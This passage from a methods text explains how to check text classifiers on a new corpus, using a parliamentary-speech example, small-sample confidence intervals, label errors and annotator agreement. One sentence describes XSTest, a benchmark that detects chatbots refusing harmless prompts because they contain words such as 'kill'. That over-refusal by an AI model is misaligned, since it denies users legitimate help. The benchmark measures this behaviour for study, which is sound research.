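The correlation is 0.86, so the classifier associates much the same words with defence in both sets of texts. If "budget" had a t-statistic of 15 in the speeches, the correlation would be negative, and the researcher would know to look for speeches about money that the classifier had labelled as defence.

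Feature congruence correlated at 0.73 with top-3 accuracy on the speeches. When Osnabrügge and colleagues kept only the topics that were above the median on both warning signs, top-3 balanced accuracy on speeches rose from 0.44 to 0.68. Researchers can use these signs to decide which topics to leave out of an analysis, but the dropped topics remain unmeasured.

Congruence can also miss gaps in coverage, because it relies on the classifier's own probabilities and on phrases that occur in both corpora. If members of parliament discuss a topic in words that the manifestos never use, the calculation excludes those words.

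Reading the texts the classifier is surest about has a similar weakness. Osnabrügge and colleagues read the ten highest-scoring speeches for each topic and found that they generally fitted the topic very well. For example, one of the top speeches for constitutionalism is about "the shape and content of the constitution". This check covers only speeches the classifier scored highly, so it could not reveal the 160 it missed.

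### Tests written for one category

When a random sample contains too few texts from a suspect category, a researcher can write some. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general method for this and a tool called CheckList. The developer lists the abilities a program needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes three kinds of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, such as "The food was not good" for a sentiment classifier. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the score in a known direction, such as adding a complaint. Templates can turn one idea into hundreds of cases. In the CheckList paper's experiment, practitioners who used the method wrote twice as many tests and found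 almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to hate speech in *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests with 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. All four classifiers they tested, two BERT models and two commercial programs, had serious weaknesses. Some reacted to particular words regardless of context and often flagged people who were objecting to hate. The BERT models also recognised hate against some groups much less often than against others, which an overall score would not show.

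These programs are now old, but the method has spread. A 2022 version of HateCheck has tests in ten languages. *XSTest* (2024), by Röttger and other colleagues, applies the same design to chatbots. It uses 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones to find chatbots that refuse harmless questions because they contain words such as "kill". A model tested today on a public test set may have seen it in training.

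Written tests are much better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out, because a classifier that passes may still fail on phrasings the test's author didn't think of. Like any targeted sample, they also can't be used to estimate accuracy on the target corpus. For the manifesto classifier, twenty invented sentences about voting systems, courts of appeal and bills of rights would quickly show which parts of constitutionalism it recognises. The random sample is needed to estimate how often those parts come up in Parliament.

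### Confirming the cause with new training data

A researcher can directly test whether a classifier is weak on a category because its training data lacks examples. They add training examples of that category, retrain the classifier and score it on new gold texts that were not used in the diagnosis or the training.

Osnabrügge and colleagues published their labelled speeches, which would be enough for a first trial on constitutionalism. A researcher could split the 4,165 speeches at random into two halves, each with about 81 speeches on the topic, and use the first half for examining the classifier's errors and for training, and the second only for scoring. The researcher could then train three versions of the classifier: one on the manifestos alone, one with the 81 constitutional speeches added, and one with 81 speeches on other topics added. The third version is a control, because adding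 speeches of any kind may help the classifier handle longer texts.

| Result on the second half | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recall on constitutionalism rises only when the added speeches are about it | The manifestos lacked examples of this kind |
| Recall rises about equally with speeches on other topics | The classifier needed practice on speeches in general |
| Recall rises, but many speeches on democracy now count as constitutionalism | The definitions overlap |
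| Recall stays near zero | The gold labels are inconsistent, or 81 examples are too few |

Precision matters here because adding training examples of one category makes the classifier more likely to predict it, which can raise recall even if the classifier has learned nothing about how that category differs from similar ones.

Tai and Li offer a rule of thumb for how many fresh texts a test needs. Suppose a change corrects $d$ of the $n$ test texts in a category and introduces no new errors. The gain in recall is $d/n$, and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{d}/n$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{d}$ standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, which means $d \approx 8$. If the change corrects a share $p$ of the category's texts, the researcher needs about $8/p$ of them. The rule underestimates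 the number needed, because most changes also introduce a few errors.

If the added speeches brought recall on constitutionalism back to its manifesto level, they would correct the classifier's labels for about 24 per cent of the speeches on that topic. The test would need about 33 speeches on constitutionalism, and the second half has 81. For freedom and human rights, it would need about 25, and there are 39. For political corruption, it would need about 38, but there are only 25, so the researcher would have to label more first. The researcher would also need more labels if the first repair failed and they used the second half to choose another, because the new repair would have to be tested on speeches that had not been used to choose it.

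## How much a small gold standard can establish

A gold standard of a few hundred texts can clearly show that a classifier has stopped recognising a category, but it usually can't show that accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, because sampling different texts could change the score by that much.

### Intervals for small counts

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around a score, calculated so that the range contains the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The textbook formula for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ texts is

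$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The textbook confidence interval works badly for small samples and extreme scores. Suppose a classifier's true recall on a category is 0.95 and the gold standard contains ten texts from it. The classifier finds all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, and the interval then runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which excludes the true value. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports a simulation of this case in which the textbook interval contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

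The Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If the classifier gets 80 of 100 texts right, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is (0.819 ± 0.081) / 1.038, or 71 to 87 per cent. Using this formula is roughly like adding four invented texts to the sample, two right and two wrong, which matters a lot for ten texts and hardly at all for a thousand. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small sets of yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a related Bayesian method, gave the best combination of narrowness and reliability.

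| Correct | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72 to 88% | 71 to 87% |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100% | 72 to 100% |
| 2 of 10 | −5 to 45% | 6 to 51% |
| 2 of 162 | −0.5 to 2.9% | 0.3 to 4.4% |

The last row gives the manifesto classifier's result on speeches about constitutionalism. On manifesto statements about the same topic, its recall was 39 of 155 (interval 19 to 33 per cent), so recall clearly collapsed on the speeches. Far fewer labels would have shown this. A random sample of 400 speeches would contain about 16 on constitutionalism, and the classifier would probably have found none of them. The Wilson interval for 0 of 16 ends at 19 per cent, below the 25 per cent recall on manifestos.

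Modest drops are harder to detect. If a classifier with a held-out accuracy of 0.835 gets 80 of 100 gold texts right, the confidence interval includes 0.835, so there may have been no drop. A sample of 100 speeches would have revealed the manifesto classifier's 13-point drop with 8 topics about 78 per cent of the time, but would not have measured its size precisely. If the classifier had got 51 of the 100 right, the drop could have been anything from 3 to 23 points.

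Held-out accuracy is also an estimate, so the uncertainty in the gap comes from both scores. If a classifier scores 0.835 on 200 held-out texts and 0.700 on 200 gold texts, the gap is 0.135, with a margin of error of 0.082.

The interval also leaves out several sources of uncertainty. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of programs that detect autism from brain scans, analyses a score of 57 out of 60. The Wilson interval is 86.3 to 98.3 per cent, and one more error would lower the accuracy by 1.67 percentage points. The calculation treats the program as fixed and the 60 people as independent, so it does not allow for choosing the best of several programs, for retraining, or for features shared by people scanned at the same site.

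### How many labels to collect

To estimate a share near $p$ within $d$ either way, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

texts. For an accuracy of 85 per cent, that is 196 texts for a margin of 5 points and 544 for a margin of 3.

| Expected score | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 896 |
| 85% | 49 | 196 | 544 |
| 95% | 18 | 73 | 203 |

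Anglin calculated similar figures with more accurate intervals and found that estimating a score of 85 per cent to within 5 points takes 194 to 199 texts. The simple formula gives too few texts for high scores. For a score of 95 per cent, Anglin found that the same margin takes 78 to 93 texts.

These numbers count only the texts used to calculate the score, which are the true members of the category for recall and the texts the classifier put there for precision. Constitutionalism makes up 3.9 per cent of the New Zealand sample. Measuring a recall of 25 per cent within 5 points would require 288 speeches on that topic, and so a random sample of about 7,400. At 45 seconds each, coding them would take over 90 hours, much longer than it took to establish that recall was close to zero.

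F1 is not a simple proportion, so none of these formulas apply to it. The usual substitute is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the labelled texts with replacement, recalculates the score each time and reports the middle 95 per cent of the results. Anglin found that with small samples these intervals miss the true F1 too often. When a category made up a tenth of 30 to 100 texts, they rarely contained it even 90 per cent of the time. Adding one invented text to each cell of the two-by-two confusion matrix before resampling brought that figure close to 95 per cent.

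### Texts from the same speaker or document

Suppose a researcher labels 400 sentences, 50 from each of eight speeches. If one speaker uses sarcasm that confuses the classifier, many of that speaker's 50 sentences will be wrong together, so the 400 sentences contain less information than 400 unrelated ones would. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect,

$$1 + \rho(B-1),$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per group. The intra-class correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between groups. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 50 sentences per speech, the design effect is 5.9, and the 400 sentences are worth about 68 independent ones. Ten sentences from each of 40 speeches would be worth about 210.

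For a true score of 90 per cent, Anglin gives the resulting margins as 9.3 points with groups of 50 and 4.3 points with groups of 10. In simulations with 5 to 50 people who each produced about 30 texts, an interval that ignored the grouping and treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 65 per cent of the time.

The simplest correction is to use the effective number of texts in the Wilson formula, reduced slightly further when there are few groups. The alternative is a bootstrap that draws whole documents rather than sentences, as Yeste and Rosso did with 2,000 resamples. Anglin gives no typical values of $\rho$ for real collections, so researchers have to estimate it from the gold standard.

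A simple random sample of individual texts from the whole target corpus mostly avoids the problem. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts that way, the ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. This result applies to conclusions about the sampled corpus, and generalising to speakers outside it requires treating the speakers as the sample.

### Testing many categories at once

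The New Zealand speeches cover 42 of the 44 topics. Even if recall on every topic were the same as in the manifestos, testing each one at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about two false alarms on average.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. For 42 topics, $z$ in the Wilson formula rises from 1.96 to 3.24, and the interval for constitutionalism widens from 0.3–4.4 per cent to 0.2–8.2 per cent. The collapse is just as clear, but smaller drops on rarer topics may not remain significant after the correction.

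Yeste and Rosso use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as findings. On average, at most 5 per cent of the findings are false, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding.

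Picking out the worst category also exaggerates how bad it is. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 0.70 on each of ten categories, and the gold standard contains ten texts from each. The lowest of the ten measured recalls will be 0.50 or less about 80 per cent of the time, even though no category is worse than the others. Testing the classifier on fresh texts from the lowest-scoring category will show whether it really is worse.

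### Errors in the gold labels

More texts do not remove mistakes in the labels. With two categories, a classifier agrees with a gold label either when both are right or when both are wrong. If the classifier's true accuracy is $a$, a share $e$ of the gold labels are wrong and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

Suppose a tenth of the labels in a binary task are wrong, independently of the classifier's own errors. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time then scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86 per cent, a loss of 9 points. The loss is $e(2a-1)$, where $a$ is the true accuracy and $e$ is the share of wrong labels, so it is larger for better classifiers. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70 per cent loses 4 points to the same labels.

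Wrong labels can also shrink or widen the gap, depending on which test set contains them. Take a classifier with true accuracies of 0.95 on the source corpus and 0.80 on the target:

| Where a tenth of the labels are wrong | Held-out accuracy | Cross-corpus accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Both test sets | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Held-out set only | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
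| Gold standard only | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The third row is a common situation, because people usually label a small gold standard more carefully than a large training corpus. The measured gap can then be small even when the real gap is large. The independence assumption is weakest for the held-out set, though, because the same annotators labelled the classifier's training data.

Using several annotators helps if their mistakes are independent. Three such annotators who are each right 90 per cent of the time produce a wrong majority for only 2.8 per cent of texts. A majority vote helps much less if they all misread the same hard texts.

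In word sense disambiguation, label errors are now about as common as the best models' errors. The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, started from a standard test set of 4,917 items that other researchers had already corrected once. Three lexicographers independently judged the 363 items where at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. When at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label, which changed 211 labels. The team dropped 56 items, 27 because at least two lexicographers found no answer possible and 29 because all three chose differently.

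They then scored the same predictions against all three sets of labels:

| System | Original labels | After the earlier correction | After the lexicographers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC (a specialised program) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH (a specialised program) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH was the best of the four on the original labels, but on the final ones it trails GPT-5.5 by more than ten points. GPT-5.5 gets about 214 of the remaining 4,861 items wrong, almost the same as the number of labels the lexicographers had just changed (211).

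The 211 changes don't give an error rate for the whole test set, because the lexicographers never saw the other 4,554 items. The selection also favours GPT-5.5, since the review could only change labels that versions of that model had disagreed with. Philippov and colleagues checked this with Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection. It gained 3.3 points from the final correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5, so the advantage seems small, unless the two models make the same mistakes. Ventirozos and colleagues' audit of car adverts was one-sided in the same way.

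Some of these items may have no right label. The three lexicographers agreed on the reviewed items with a kappa of only 0.537. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 95.6 to 98.7 per cent.

### Annotator agreement as a ceiling

If people can't agree on the labels, no classifier can match every annotator, and researchers often defend a modest score by saying it is close to human agreement. Kim and Yang defended their macro-F1 this way, but they compared it with the annotators' kappa, which is on a different scale.

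Accuracy and kappa are on different scales, so comparing them directly can mislead. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 78.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and a kappa of 0.723 for the human annotators, on a corpus of arguments about topics such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. About 56 per cent of the sentences contain no argument, 24 per cent argue against and 19 per cent argue for, so two annotators who chose at random in these proportions would agree about 41 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.723 therefore corresponds to an agreement of 0.41 + 0.723 × 0.59, or about 84 per cent. The model is about six points below the humans, although 78.0 per cent looks higher than 0.723.

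Even on the same scale, a classifier's score can exceed the agreement between two people. Suppose two annotators are each right 90 per cent of the time on a two-category task, with independent errors. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the texts, but a perfect classifier would agree with either of them on 90 per cent. A classifier that scores 82 per cent against one annotator therefore matches the other annotator and could still gain eight points.

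The 59 to 70 per cent that Osnabrügge and colleagues cite for human coders is a poor guide to speeches with 44 topics, because it comes from manifesto statements in only three categories. Their own check is better because everyone labelled the same 250 speeches:

| Who matches the main coder | 44 topics | 8 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Three other trained coders, on average | 50% | 64% |
| The manifesto classifier, on all 4,165 speeches | 41% | 51% |

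The classifier was 9 points below the other coders with 44 topics and 13 points below with 8, so it had room to improve. It also agreed less with the three other coders (37 and 50 per cent) than they did with the main coder, so the main coder's personal habits do not explain the gap.

A later classifier did better. In *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models*, Wang (2023) trained RoBERTa on some of the main coder's labelled speeches and tested it on others. With 44 topics it matched the main coder on 52.7 per cent of speeches, and with 8 topics on 63.1 per cent, about as often as the other coders did. The other coders knew the Manifesto Project's rules, but RoBERTa had been trained on examples of how the main coder applied them. A classifier trained on one person's labels can in principle agree with that person more often than any colleague does.

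A researcher can therefore fairly defend a classifier as "close to the ceiling" only after scoring people and the classifier with the same measure, on the same texts, against the same labels. The check on AI-written fiction, where the classifier was right about as often as the two annotators agreed, came close to meeting these conditions. The classifier's errors should also fall mainly on the texts where people disagree. Suppose two annotators agree on 240 of 300 texts. If the classifier is right on 95 per cent of the 240, most of its errors are on hard texts. If it is right on only 80 per cent, it makes 48 errors that disagreement between annotators can't explain.

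### One target corpus

The interval around a cross-corpus accuracy applies only to the corpus the gold texts came from. Annotating a thousand more speeches from New Zealand would narrow it but wouldn't show how accurate the classifier is on debates in Canada.

Osnabrügge and colleagues also tested their classifier on a second target. The Manifesto Project's coder for the United States labelled speeches from the House of Representatives, and 150 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and some with segmentation errors. The classifier's accuracy was 44 per cent with 44 topics and 52 per cent with 8, close to the New Zealand results. This is encouraging, but with only 150 speeches the margin of error around 44 per cent runs from 36 to 52. Both targets are English-language parliamentary speeches from 1987 to 2002, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifier would do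 on press releases or tweets.

Accuracy averaged 71 per cent across Apartsin and Aperstein's five clinical collections, but it varied between them with a standard deviation of about 21 points. If we treat the five as a random draw from possible clinical collections, the margin of error around that average is about 26 points. Labelling more texts in each collection would hardly reduce it.

If the classifier has one known target corpus, all 300 labels should therefore come from it, but if it will be used on many unknown corpora, the labels should come from several. Suppose the true accuracies on different corpora average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With all 300 labels in one corpus, the estimate of the average has a standard error of about 10 points. Spreading them over three corpora reduces it to about 6 points, and over ten to about 4.

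### Tuning on the gold standard

Like a held-out set, a gold standard becomes less useful as a test each time a researcher uses it to make a decision. Suppose someone tries ten versions of a classifier on 300 gold texts and keeps the best. If all ten have a true accuracy of 0.70 and their errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 0.74 on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because versions of one classifier make many of the same errors, but it grows as the gold standard shrinks.

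Choosing a cut-off, rewording a category definition after reading the errors and deciding when to stop training all count as uses of the gold standard. Yeste and Rosso note that they used their validation texts to select models and decide when to stop training, so the error rates they later measured on the same texts may be slightly too low.

If 300 labels are too few to set some aside for tuning, a researcher can use five-fold cross-validation, choosing the cut-off on four parts and scoring the fifth, with each part held out in turn. If the researcher then changes the method in response to the scores, new scores on the same labels are a less independent test.

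### Correcting totals with the labels

Many researchers care less about individual labels than about totals, such as the share of speeches on health. Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of predictions with a small number of gold labels to estimate them. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the classifier flags a text and $y$ is 1 when it truly belongs to the category, the estimated share is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr),$$

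with the first sum over all $N$ unlabelled texts and the second over the $n$ gold texts.

Suppose a classifier flags 12 per cent of 10,000 speeches as being about health. In a random gold sample of 200 of these speeches, it flags 23, while the coder labels 18 as being about health. The classifier overcounts by 5 in 200, or 2.5 points, so the corrected share is 9.5 per cent. This correction measures the classifier's errors in the target corpus, so it does not have to assume, as corrections for label shift do, that the classifier makes the same errors in both corpora. It only needs the gold texts to be a random sample of the target corpus.

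The classifier narrows the margin of error more when it makes fewer mistakes. If 9 of the 23 flags are false alarms and the classifier missed 4 health speeches, the margin is 3.6 points, barely narrower than the 4.0 points from the 200 labels alone. With three mistakes instead of 13, the margin would be 1.8 points.

Yeste and Rosso tested prediction-powered inference on differences between groups. They compared each pair of nine source languages on how often their texts appeal to each of 19 values, which makes 684 comparisons. The expert labels showed a significant difference in 126 of them. Counting the classifier's labels, with thresholds matched to the annotated sample, found 49 per cent of the 126. Prediction-powered inference found 86 per cent with about 58 annotated documents per language, and the annotated documents alone found 74 per cent.

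With about 22 documents per language, the method found 60 per cent of the differences, compared with 51 per cent for counting. With about 6 documents, it did worse than counting. Yeste and Rosso therefore recommend using it with at least about 20 documents per group. However, their annotators labelled every sentence, and 200 documents contained about 5,700 sentences, or more than 600 per language. Twenty single labels per group would be far too few. A different team annotated each language, so the correction partly reproduces each team's habits.

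### Training on the gold standard instead

The labels can also serve as training data. In a reply to Osnabrügge and colleagues, Wang wrote that the 4,165 speeches labelled to check the manifesto classifier were enough to train a replacement. Wang trained RoBERTa on 2,915 of the speeches, used 625 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 625, averaging over five random splits. On the same test speeches, RoBERTa scored 52.7 per cent with 44 topics, compared with 41.4 per cent for the manifesto classifier. With 8 topics, RoBERTa scored 63.1 per cent and the manifesto classifier 51.5 per cent.

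Wang changed both the model and its training data, and gained nearly 12 points. Aßenmacher and colleagues' BERT and the logistic regression both learned from manifestos, and BERT scored about 5 points higher on the speeches with 8 topics. So perhaps half of Wang's gain comes from a better model and half from training on speeches.

Wang also found that 300 training speeches were enough to beat the manifesto classifier. But the experiment split the speeches outside the training pool evenly between testing and validation, so it had nearly 1,900 more labelled speeches for choosing the best version of the model. Someone with only 300 labels would have to take the validation texts from those 300 and would have none left for testing.

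RoBERTa's advantage largely disappeared on rare topics. The whole collection contains only ten speeches on underprivileged minority groups, so RoBERTa had about seven to train on, while the manifesto classifier had well over a thousand statements. A researcher could train on both, using the manifestos for the rare topics and the speeches for the rest.

Once the speeches from New Zealand's Parliament become training data, the 52.7 per cent is a held-out accuracy, measured on speeches that share their segmentation, topic mix, vocabulary and coder with the training set. The 150 labelled speeches from the House of Representatives would be a natural first test of how well that accuracy carries over.
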